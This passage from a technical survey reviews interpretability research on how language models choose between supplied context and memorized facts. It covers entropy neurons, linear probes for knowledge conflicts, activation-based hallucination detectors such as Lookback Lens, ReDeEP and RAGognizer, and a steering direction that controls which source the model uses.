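where $x$ is the final vector, $w_t$ the unembedding vector for the token, and $s(x)$ the spread of the values in $x$. An entropy neuron adds a vector that is almost perpendicular to every $w_t$. The numerator barely changes, but $s(x)$ grows, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose London leads Paris by 2 and these are the only candidates. London then has a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles $s(x)$, the lead falls to 1 and the probability to 73%, but London still ranks first.

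Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this explanation in GPT-2 small. They found that the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions almost to zero, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions. They then measured how setting neurons to their average values changed the model's predictions. Holding the normalization fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar neurons in other models, including Llama-2-7B. Direct logit attribution would largely miss these neurons because it normally treats the normalization as fixed.

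Stolfo and colleagues linked entropy neurons to copying by giving GPT-2 small each 100-token passage twice in a row. During the second copy, they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its first-copy average, and the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. So this neuron normally makes the model much less confident when it repeats text. When they disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity fell almost to its first-copy level. The induction heads therefore help activate a neuron that reduces confidence in the continuation they predict. This resembles copy suppression, but the neuron shrinks all the logits together.

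### Entropy neurons in a knowledge conflict

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons also affect the choice between context and memory. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In each model, they selected between 0.07% and 0.2% of the last layer's neurons (12 in Phi-1.5) and set each to its average value. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons from that layer.

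The table shows how often the source of the answer changed. The last two columns give the share of answers that became context answers, first for memory answers and then for answers that matched neither source. The averages for random neurons are in parentheses.

| Model | All prompts that changed source | Memory to context | Neither to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
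| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context and play a significant role in the choice of source. In most of the models, the effect is larger than chance would suggest. The entropy neurons changed more answers than at least 98% of random sets of neurons in GPT-2 small, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and more than 91% to 93% of them in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. But the effect is tiny, and in four of the five models it mainly turned answers that matched neither source into context answers. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, memory answers became context answers less often than with random neurons. Only Mistral-7B-v0.1 shows a clear shift from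 memory to context.

The mechanism should have only a small effect, because the models always wrote their highest-scoring token, and shrinking every logit by the same factor doesn't change which token that is. The few changes presumably came from the neurons' slight effects on particular tokens. More extreme interventions changed more answers, but not consistently. Setting the neurons to unusually high values changed the source of the answer in 99.5% of prompts for Llama-3-8B and 1.0% for Phi-1.5, and the Llama figure probably reflects general damage to the model.

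Entropy neurons may matter more for judging whether an answer is reliable. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied answers based on supplied text in open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Ablating the five strongest induction heads made correct answers less likely and raised entropy, so the net effect of these heads is to make the model more confident. But in the three models where they measured entropy neurons, ablating the heads also tended to reduce those neurons' activity, and ablating the neurons themselves lowered entropy. When induction heads copy a correct answer from the document, they therefore also activate neurons that make the model less certain of it, so the answer can look as uncertain as a guess.

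## Whether the model registers that context and memory conflict

If a prompt says that London is the capital of France, researchers can test whether the model's activations show that the sentence contradicts its memory and, separately, whether they show which city the model will name. Detecting the conflict would let a system warn its user, while predicting the answer would let a developer step in only when the model is about to use the wrong source. Probes can do both with fair accuracy in the models tested, but it is much less clear what the probes are detecting.

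### Probing for a conflict

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions from NQ-Swap with one of two passages. One passage supported the memorized answer and the other contained a false substitute. They recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt and trained a logistic regression as a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart:

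$$P(\text{conflict}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $w$ is a vector of learned weights, which defines a direction. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a conflict. Each layer had its own probe, so comparing the probes shows where in the network a conflict is easiest to detect.

The probes did no better than guessing in the first layers. Accuracy began to rise around layer 8, reached 90% at layer 13 or 14 of 32, and then fell slightly. Probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers did much worse after layer 14, so those later components probably add little new information about the conflict. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap and two other datasets. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto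 and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise towards the middle layers in Gemma2-9B, then presented a steering method called SpARE.

The exact accuracy is less certain than the layer. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and got about 80% accuracy, again at layer 13.

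The location also depends on the kind of conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) compared conflicting and consistent versions of the same inputs and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting input scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one (0.5 for guessing). The AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers for most types of conflict, but the signal developed differently from type to type.

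### Probing for the source of the answer

For the second question, Zhao and colleagues kept only the prompts with a false passage and divided them by whether Llama3-8B had given the context answer or the memory answer. New probes then had to predict which it would be. These improved until about layer 16, or layer 17 in some of the other tests. (The paper plots their accuracy without stating a peak value.)

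The values in the residual stream were also more unequal when the model used the context than when it used memory, with a few large values and many close to zero. The vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, but the second is far more concentrated in this sense. Three measures of concentration agreed, and the gap was clear from layer 20 to layer 30, while the overall size of the vectors did not differ significantly. Because the gap is clearest after the source probes have peaked, it could well be a by-product of the choice, for instance of attention heads copying the context answer in later layers.

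Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, studied the same question in Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They first recorded each model's own answer about a subject, whether or not it was true. They then put a contradictory statement before the same query, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", and trained probes to predict whether the model would repeat the statement or give its original answer. The best result was 87%, in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, at the last token of the relation in the query. Feed-forward activations were more informative than attention outputs. The probes also beat chance at the false name, which comes before the query.

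This study had better controls than most:

- The researchers trained on some groups of relations and tested on another, with no similar subjects or objects in both. A probe could therefore not succeed just by learning that models remember, say, religions better than employers.
- They balanced the two kinds of answer, so that always predicting "context" would score 50%.
- They trained a probe on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false name and so cannot carry information about it. This probe scored about 50%.

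But the first-token control doesn't rule out that a probe detects how familiar the subject is, rather than a choice between sources. In all four models, subjects were more frequent in a large collection of training text when the model answered from memory than when it followed the context, so familiarity helps to predict the answer. The first token is often only a fragment of the subject's name and may reveal little about familiarity. The results also depended on which context answers the researchers sampled to balance the data, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points.

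Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a correlation and did not test prompts in which context and memory agree. Kahardipraja and colleagues' source probe has the same gap.

### Conflicts during step-by-step reasoning

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, looked for conflict signals as models wrote out their reasoning. They used three models that accept images: R1-Onevision-7B, Ocean-R1-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2V-11B-cot. The conflicts were between image and text, image and memory, or text and memory. They used GPT-5 to label the claims in each response that reflected a conflict, then trained a probe to predict those labels from the activations at each token.

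In the two 7B models, the signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22 of 28. In the Llama model, the researchers chose layer 39 of 40. They describe the layers in all three models as middle to late, but layer 39 is almost at the end.

A linear probe reached an AUC of 93% to 99% when it scored each labeled phrase by its strongest token. This overstates how well the probe would work as a live detector, because someone has to mark the phrases first. On individual tokens, it missed 46.6% of those with a conflict and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the rest. If 5% of tokens involve a conflict, which is about the rate in these responses, roughly four out of five flagged tokens would be false alarms.

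The probe was very good at telling the three types of conflict apart, but it could have done so from the style of the prompts alone. The image–text conflicts used natural photographs with misleading descriptions. The image–memory conflicts used AI-generated pictures of impossible scenes, with an instruction to reason in four steps. The text–memory conflicts used questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, followed by a list of wrong answers.

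That objection doesn't apply to distinguishing conflict tokens from other tokens within a response. But GPT-5 mostly applied the conflict labels to claims that were wrong, so a probe that detected errors or doubt might do just as well. Tang and colleagues argue that the agreement between three models makes an artifact unlikely. This support is weak because all three models received prompts built in the same way and GPT-5 labeled all the responses.

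### What else a conflict probe might detect

The accuracy of 90% in Llama3-8B shows that the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but the cause may be something other than a conflict with memory. In NQ-Swap, the two passages differ by a substituted name, and the substitute often fits badly. A model given the statement that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 could represent it as odd without retrieving the correct country from memory. The same problem affects the source probes of Tighidet and colleagues, who chose the false answers to which each model assigned the lowest probability. Some false statements are more absurd than others, and a probe might use that absurdity to predict whether the model will answer from context or memory.

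Zhao and colleagues did rule out some explanations. They used different questions for training and testing, so the probe couldn't memorize which questions had a conflict. Each question also appeared with both passages, so its topic gives nothing away. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) uses a similar control in tests of behavior, with the same question and the same number of passages in the conflict and no-conflict conditions. But neither design separates a conflict with memory from a passage that is merely strange. Three further tests would help:

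- **Unknown facts.** Researchers could substitute names in passages about facts the model doesn't know. There would be no memory to contradict, so a genuine conflict probe should fall to chance, while a detector of odd names would still succeed.
- **False memories.** They could find questions that the model answers wrongly from memory and supply an unaltered, true passage. This would create a conflict without any substitution.
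- **Irrelevant substitutions.** They could replace a name that has no bearing on the question. The passage would be just as odd, but the answer would still agree with memory.

The repeat of the experiment by Laraspata and colleagues offers a hint about the first test. Their counts include all 4,746 pairs in NQ-Swap, which suggests that they did not exclude questions Llama-3-8B couldn't answer. Suppose the model knows a share $k$ of the answers. A probe that responded only to real conflicts would have to guess on the others, so its accuracy could be at most

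$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

To reach 80% accuracy, the model would need to have memorized at least 60% of the answers, which seems high for a model of this size on real search queries. Some of the accuracy therefore probably comes from the substitution itself. The model may also sometimes detect a wrong answer when it couldn't have produced the right one.

Laraspata and colleagues tested a conflict probe trained on NQ-Swap on different material. They gave Llama-3-8B questions together with answers that other models had written, some of them false. They expected the false answers to contradict the model's memory and the probe to detect the conflict, but the AUC stayed close to 0.5. Accuracy was particularly poor in layers 15 to 25, where the probe had worked well on NQ-Swap. They also tried the reverse in Falcon-7B, training probes to detect false answers and testing them on knowledge conflicts.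 A probe on the model's output logits scored 62.6% on false answers and 51.9% on knowledge conflicts. These results show that the NQ-Swap probe isn't a general detector of false statements. They don't rule out a general conflict signal, because the prompts had a different form and the model may not have memorized the right answers.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested probes across a larger change of subject. They trained the probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on programming tasks in which the prompt said, for instance, that a Python function no longer existed. In Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy was mostly near 50%, but it was higher in layers 18 to 21 of the largest model, peaking at 80.65%. Probes that could learn more complex patterns did not transfer much better. Bae and colleagues conclude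 that these models don't strongly represent conflict in general as a single direction, but see signs of a more general representation in the largest one.

It is not entirely clear whether the paper's probes detect the source of the model's response or a conflict between context and memory. The paper describes the labels as the source of the response, but counts its data by whether the statement in the prompt was true or conflicting. The 8B model followed the false statement in fewer than 3% of the capital-city prompts, which would leave very few context-based answers to train the probes on, so the probes were probably detecting conflicts.

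### Does detection come before the choice?

In Llama3-8B, the conflict signal peaks at layer 13 or 14 and the source signal at about layer 16. Zhao and colleagues take this to suggest that the model detects the conflict before it decides which source to use. The order fits that account, since a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

But a linear probe's accuracy peaks where the information is easiest to read, which may not be where the network computes it. Predicting the source may also be the harder task, which could make its accuracy peak later even if both signals arose together. In the SpARE experiments, Llama3-8B gave the memory answer to only about 27% of NQ-Swap prompts without any intervention, so the probe has fewer examples of that kind to learn from. The peaks are only two or three layers apart.

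The model may have no step that detects conflict. Suppose attention heads bring London to the last position while other components bring Paris. A probe could then detect a conflict simply because both answers are present. If later layers keep adding to each answer until one is clearly ahead, a probe could then read which source the answer came from, even though nothing in the network has compared the two answers or used their disagreement. *Where Knowledge Collides* favors this kind of explanation for conflicts between memorized facts.

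Only an intervention can distinguish these accounts. If the choice depends on detection, removing the conflict signal around layer 14 should change which source the model uses. Bae and colleagues came closest to this test by shifting activations along their probes' directions. Depending on the model and dataset, this changed 0% to 23% of the answers that could have changed in the intended way. The effects may be weak because the model mostly doesn't use the signal, even though probes can read it, as also seems to be the case with information about a source's authority. It is equally possible that the researchers chose the wrong direction or layer.

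### Whether models mention the conflict

A more ordinary test of whether a model has noticed a conflict is whether it mentions it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models multiple-choice questions with a document that supported a wrong answer, and asked for a short justification. All five models reliably answered these questions correctly without the document, so every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 did so most often.

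Gemini and the two open-weight models pointed out the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning than in the justification shown to the user, while Claude pointed it out more often in the justification. Checking only final answers would therefore underestimate how often some models had detected the conflict.

In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the memory answer. This resembles the sequence that Zhao and colleagues propose, but the plausibility of the document could explain both whether a model mentions the conflict and which answer it gives. On psychology questions, the models followed the false documents most often and mentioned the conflict least often. Some responses, particularly from Gemini and Qwen, pointed out the contradiction but still gave the document's answer.

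## Detecting answers that depart from the context

Models mention only some of the conflicts between their documents and memorized facts, so a developer who needs answers to be faithful to the documents can't rely on the model to point out where they depart. Researchers have therefore tried to detect unsupported text from a model's activations. They usually call text a *hallucination* if it contradicts the document or adds something the document doesn't contain, even if it is true.

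Detecting answers that depart from the context is a broader task than probing for a knowledge conflict, because a model can also invent a detail it never memorized. Most of the results below are AUCs for telling unsupported text from supported text, where 0.5 is chance.

### The lookback ratio

A model that is inventing details may attend less to the document and more to what it has just written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this idea into a number for each attention head:

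$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{context}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{context}}$ is the head's average attention weight on the tokens of the prompt, and $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$ is its average weight on the tokens the model has generated so far. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, the model has generated 50, and a head puts 40% of its attention on the prompt. Each prompt token gets 0.004 on average and each new token 0.012, so the ratio is 0.004 / 0.016, or 0.25. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 150 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5.

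Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so it produces 1,024 ratios for every token it writes. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. For training data, they had the model summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. About half of the summaries and a third of the answers contained unsupported text.

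The lookback classifier had an AUC of 0.85 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.82 the other way around. A similar classifier that used the residual stream at layer 28 did about as well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85. But in these tests the classifiers received stretches of text that were either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, and in real use nobody has marked where such stretches begin and end. With a sliding window of eight tokens instead, the lookback classifier's AUC on the task it wasn't trained on fell to 0.66, and the residual-stream classifier's fell below 0.6.

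With the sliding window, the residual-stream classifier had an AUC of at least 0.95 on the task it was trained on, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the lookback classifier. The residual stream presumably contains more information about which text is unsupported, but much of what the classifier learns from it seems specific to that task.

The signal was spread over many heads. A classifier using only the 10 most important heads did clearly worse than one using all of them, while one using 100 did nearly as well. For some of the useful heads, more attention to the newly generated text, rather than to the context, was a sign of a correct answer. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself.

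### Moving the classifier to another model

Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 attention heads, more than the 7B model, so a classifier trained on the 7B model's ratios can't be applied to it directly. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. On marked stretches of text, the transferred classifier had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.84 for a classifier trained on the 13B model itself.

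A translation of this kind is needed even when two models have the same shape. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the lookback ratios of heads with the same layer and number in the two models had a correlation of only 0.04.

Their own detector ignores the numbering by treating the heads in each layer as an unordered set and giving no fixed meaning to a layer's position. It can therefore be trained on several models and then used to monitor one that was not part of its training. In tests with 16 models and six datasets, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. The tests covered both hallucinations and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules.

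### Choosing among continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used their classifier while the model was writing. The model writes eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier scores them, and the system keeps the best one and repeats the process. The classifier scores continuations rather than single tokens because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so every candidate for that token has the same ratios.

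Using the lookback classifier to choose among eight attempts raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of correct summaries on XSum, a set of news articles, from 49.0% to 58.6%. On Natural Questions, correct answers rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. Choosing with the residual-stream classifiers did not improve the summaries, so the benefit didn't come just from having eight attempts. A text-based checker did about as well as the lookback classifier, but it was trained on roughly 731,000 examples instead of 1,000.

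GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the summaries, so part of the gain could reflect its standards. In a check of 70 summaries, though, its judgments agreed with people's 97% of the time. The method also can't help when all eight continuations contain an error, and it makes the model write about eight times as much text.

### ReDeEP: separate scores for context and memory

In the usual account, attention heads retrieve information from the context and feed-forward layers supply memorized facts. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) scored the two separately in *ReDeEP*. They developed their scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat with RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in models' responses to supplied text.

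The *external context score* measures whether the model is writing about what a head attends to. For each head, the researchers take the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights, average their vectors from the last layer, and compare the result with the last-layer vector at the current position:

$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos\Bigl(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^{L},\; x_n^{L}\Bigr)$$

where $I$ is the set of attended tokens and $L$ the last layer. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average score for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The detector uses only *copying heads*, whose weights tend to raise the logit of whatever token they attend to.

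The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The researchers apply the logit lens just before and just after the layer, then compare the two sets of probabilities:

$$P_n^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\bigl(q_{\text{before}},\, q_{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two sets are identical and grows the more they differ. In later layers, this score was higher for hallucinated responses.

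The second score measures less than its name suggests. Suppose a layer changes the probabilities from 70% London and 30% Paris to 30% London and 70% Paris. The divergence is 0.08. It would be the same for the reverse change, so the score doesn't show whether the layer moved the prediction towards memory or towards context. A layer that recalls a fact the model was already about to state would score close to zero. This may be why Sun and colleagues found lower scores when Llama-2-7B-Chat could have answered correctly without the document.

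The detector adds up the memory scores of selected late layers and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads:

$$H_n = \alpha \sum_{l} P_n^{l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{l,h} E_n^{l,h}$$

with positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average over all tokens is the score for the response. A second version compares passages instead of single tokens.

On RAGTruth, the token version had an AUC of 0.73 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. The best of more than a dozen other methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71, so the lead was small. The passage version had a clearer lead on Dolly, a second dataset, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the best alternatives.

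Sun and colleagues also tested whether the selected components affect the model's answers. Adding noise to the attention of 32 copying heads, or multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten, reduced the likelihood of truthful responses more than doing the same to neighboring components. This shows that the model is sensitive to these components, but a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and the test did not show that the changes produced hallucinations like those that occur naturally.

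The accompanying intervention, AARF, acts only when a token's score $H_n$ exceeds a threshold. It then scales up the output of the copying heads and scales down the output of the selected feed-forward layers. GPT-4o compared responses with and without AARF on both datasets, and its ratings suggested that AARF made hallucinations somewhat less common.

### FACTUM: false citations in long reports

*FACTUM*, a study of citations by Dassen and colleagues, found that feed-forward layers are less active when a model cites the wrong source. If relying too much on memory caused hallucinations, these layers should be more active in such cases. In one example, the model correctly states that the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. A reader who checks the source would conclude that the claim is wrong.

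Dassen and colleagues gave each model up to 15 documents and had it write a report with a numbered source after each statement. They computed four scores at the token for the source's number:

- *Contextual alignment* is the cosine between the model's vector at that token and an average of the document tokens' vectors, weighted by a head's attention. Unlike ReDeEP's context score, it leaves out the instructions and the question.
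- *Attention sink usage* is the share of a head's attention that goes to the very first token of the input. Many heads attend heavily to this token, and the researchers suspect that this helps the model to combine information from a long text.
- *Parametric force* is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream.
- *Pathway alignment* is the cosine between the vectors that attention and the feed-forward layer add. It is positive when they push in the same direction and negative when they oppose each other.

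A logistic regression on features from all four scores had an AUC of 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same procedure with ReDeEP's two scores reached 0.67 and 0.54. Still, for the 8B model, only a third of the citations that the four-score detector flagged were false, and it missed almost a third of the false ones.

Correct citations had greater parametric force whichever of three classifiers Dassen and colleagues used to select the features. They interpret the greater force as memory corroborating the document. That is plausible, though the length of a vector doesn't show what information it carries. *FACTUM* and ReDeEP also measure different things, because a layer can add a long vector without changing the predicted word much.

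Dassen and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that larger models shift from having the two pathways agree to having them contribute different information. Correct citations had higher pathway alignment in the 3B model, but lower alignment in the 8B model according to the best classifier. However, the other two classifiers selected features that pointed the other way in the 8B model. The study covers only two models, with 93 and 107 false citations, which is too little data to establish an effect of model size.

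### Reading one model's answer with another

All the methods so far need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, except where researchers translate between models. Many companies use closed models such as GPT-4, whose activations they can't see. A *proxy detector* instead gives the document, the question and the finished answer to a small open model and reads that model's activations.

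*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses context and memory scores like those of ReDeEP as inputs to a detector. A version for financial questions computes these scores in Qwen3-0.6B, and classifiers trained on them also worked on responses from the closed model GPT-4.1-mini.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven open-weight models as readers of other models' answers. The readers came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Pythia and Llama-3 families and had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Detection used 18 kinds of signal from each reader, including every head's attention to the document, the size of feed-forward outputs, and how the prediction changed through the layers. The best setup for each reader had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth. On responses written by GPT-4, the two best readers reached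 0.85. Size made little difference, and the smallest Qwen model did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Singh and colleagues compare these figures with ReDeEP's 0.73, but the comparison is uneven because they trained the classifier on more than 10,000 RAGTruth responses and included the output of a separate text-based hallucination detector among its signals.

A proxy detector also measures something different from what ReDeEP measures. The activations show how the reader model processes the answer, but give no direct evidence of how the writer model produced it. If GPT-4 recalls a fact from memory and the document happens to contain the same fact, the detector won't flag the answer. Proxies can still check whether an answer is faithful to the context, but their success doesn't support any particular theory of why the writer departed from the document.

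### Whether detectors work on new data

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that differences between RAGTruth's three tasks explain much of ReDeEP's performance. Models hallucinate far more often when describing a business from structured data than in the other two tasks, so a detector can score well by recognizing the task. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat hallucinated in each task, with the AUCs of ReDeEP and of a linear probe on the model's activations.

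| Task | Responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Describing a business from data | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Summarization | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |

ReDeEP did worse within every single task than on the three together, and for business descriptions it did worse than chance. Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that ignores the response and labels every business description a hallucination. It had an AUC of 0.71. Their figures imply that business descriptions made up about 54% of the hallucinated responses in the test data but only 12% of the others, and for a yes-or-no rule the AUC is

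$$0.5 + \frac{0.54 - 0.12}{2} = 0.71$$

The conflict probes had a similar weakness, since they may have detected how researchers built the prompts. Here the shortcut was easy to find in the activations, because a linear probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat's last layer recognized the structured-data task perfectly.

The performance of five detectors tuned or trained on RAGTruth fell almost to chance when they were tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52, and the best of the five only 0.55. ReDeEP was also sensitive to its settings. For Llama-3-8B, its AUC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with those chosen for RAGTruth. *LUMINA*, which presents another detector based on context and memory signals, also argues that earlier methods need too much tuning.

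Some of this drop may come from the test itself. People labeled the RAGTruth responses, while Llama-3-70B judged the SQuAD answers, so the two sets may define hallucination slightly differently. But transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also poor, with most AUCs between 0.45 and 0.6. The researchers had chosen each detector's settings on the three tasks together, which probably made this second test harder than necessary. With these settings, the linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.57 even when trained and tested on question answering alone.

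The proxy detectors had a milder version of the problem. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection that Singh and colleagues kept out of training, the seven readers had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, against 50% for guessing. MiniCheck-FT5, a text-based fact checker, reached 75%. In each model, six to nine signals reversed direction on the new data. The size of feed-forward outputs reversed in all seven, which is further evidence against a fixed link between feed-forward activity and hallucination. Singh and colleagues blame document length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. Their RAGTruth figures also combine the three tasks, so the detectors may have benefited from the same shortcut as ReDeEP.

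Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) provide better evidence in *RAGognizer*. They attached a small classifier to the middle layer of a model and trained the two together, which made the model's activations separate supported from unsupported tokens more clearly. Their training data used facts from Wikipedia dated after May 23, 2024, so the models that wrote the responses could not have memorized them. In half of the prompts, the documents did not contain the answer.

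The table shows AUCs for individual tokens on three sets of questions. An asterisk means the detector was trained on other examples from the same set. LettuceDetect uses only the text. The Lookback Lens and RAGognizer figures come from running Qwen3-4B on answers that other models wrote.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.96* | 0.61 | 0.69 |
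| Lookback Lens | 0.85* | 0.78* | – |
| RAGognizer | 0.90 | 0.93* | 0.77 |

RAGognizer's 0.90 on RAGTruth is well above chance, and the detector can't have succeeded by recognizing business descriptions because this test used only the question-answering task. However, its training data included responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Mistral model, which also generated part of RAGTruth, so the source models were partly familiar. The drop to 0.77 on HDM-Bench may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material. Poor generalization isn't limited to detectors that use internal signals, since LettuceDetect's results show that detectors that read only text can also fail on new data.

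The joint training also made the models hallucinate less. Llama-2-7B-Chat's hallucination rate on the RAGognize test fell from 57% to 13%, mostly because it learned to refuse questions that the documents couldn't answer. Qwen3-4B's rate fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%, because the newer model already rarely hallucinated on this test.

### Why attention does not establish support

In one business description from RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B-Chat writes that an Indian restaurant has free WiFi, although the record it was given lists WiFi as "no". A head that attended to the WiFi entry while the model wrote this would have a high lookback ratio. ReDeEP's context score could also be high, because it measures similarity and both the entry and the sentence are about WiFi.

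This kind of failure seems to be common. Sun and colleagues took hallucinated responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, found the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote the unsupported part, and used GPT-4o to judge whether that passage could reveal the error. It could in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right evidence but written something else. The researchers suspect that copy-suppressing heads may have removed the information later, but they did not test this. Because of this finding, they designed AARF to amplify what copying heads write instead of changing where those heads attend.

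Strong attention to the right facts can be a sign of hallucination. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat questions about films with lists of short facts, such as a film's release year. Hallucinated answers often came with an unusually large share of attention on the facts that linked the question to its answer. The researchers therefore also measured the similarity between the model's vectors at the answer tokens and its vectors for the retrieved facts. Low similarity was strongly associated with hallucination. However, high similarity doesn't establish that the facts support the answer, since a sentence and its denial can have very similar vectors.

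Checking whether a document supports an answer requires comparing their claims, which text-based checkers try to do. Ridder and colleagues compared RAGognizer with one such checker, MiniCheck-7B, on ConflictQA, a set of questions with documents that agree or disagree with what models have memorized. When the document contradicted memory, MiniCheck-7B had an AUC of 0.95 and RAGognizer 0.94. RAGognizer needs much less computation because it adds only 3.7 million parameters to a model and scores each token as the model writes it, while MiniCheck-7B is a separate model with about 7 billion parameters.

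## A single direction in the activations that selects the source

A detector can flag an unsupported answer but can't correct it. The simplest way to control the model would be to adjust one number inside it, raising the number to make the model follow its documents and lowering it to make the model answer from memory. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found such a number that works in three families of models. It is harder to establish whether models use this number when nobody adjusts it.

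### Pairs of prompts that differ in one instruction

Minder and colleagues told the model which source to use, whereas most conflict tests observe which one it prefers. They wrote pairs of prompts containing the same false statement and the same question. One prompt in each pair adds "Only listen to the context" and the other adds "Ignore the context". If the statement is that the capital of France is London, the right answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second. Since only the instruction differs, it must be the source of any difference in the activations.

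The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with both answers correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model that always copied the context would get half of the prompts right but have a pair accuracy of zero.

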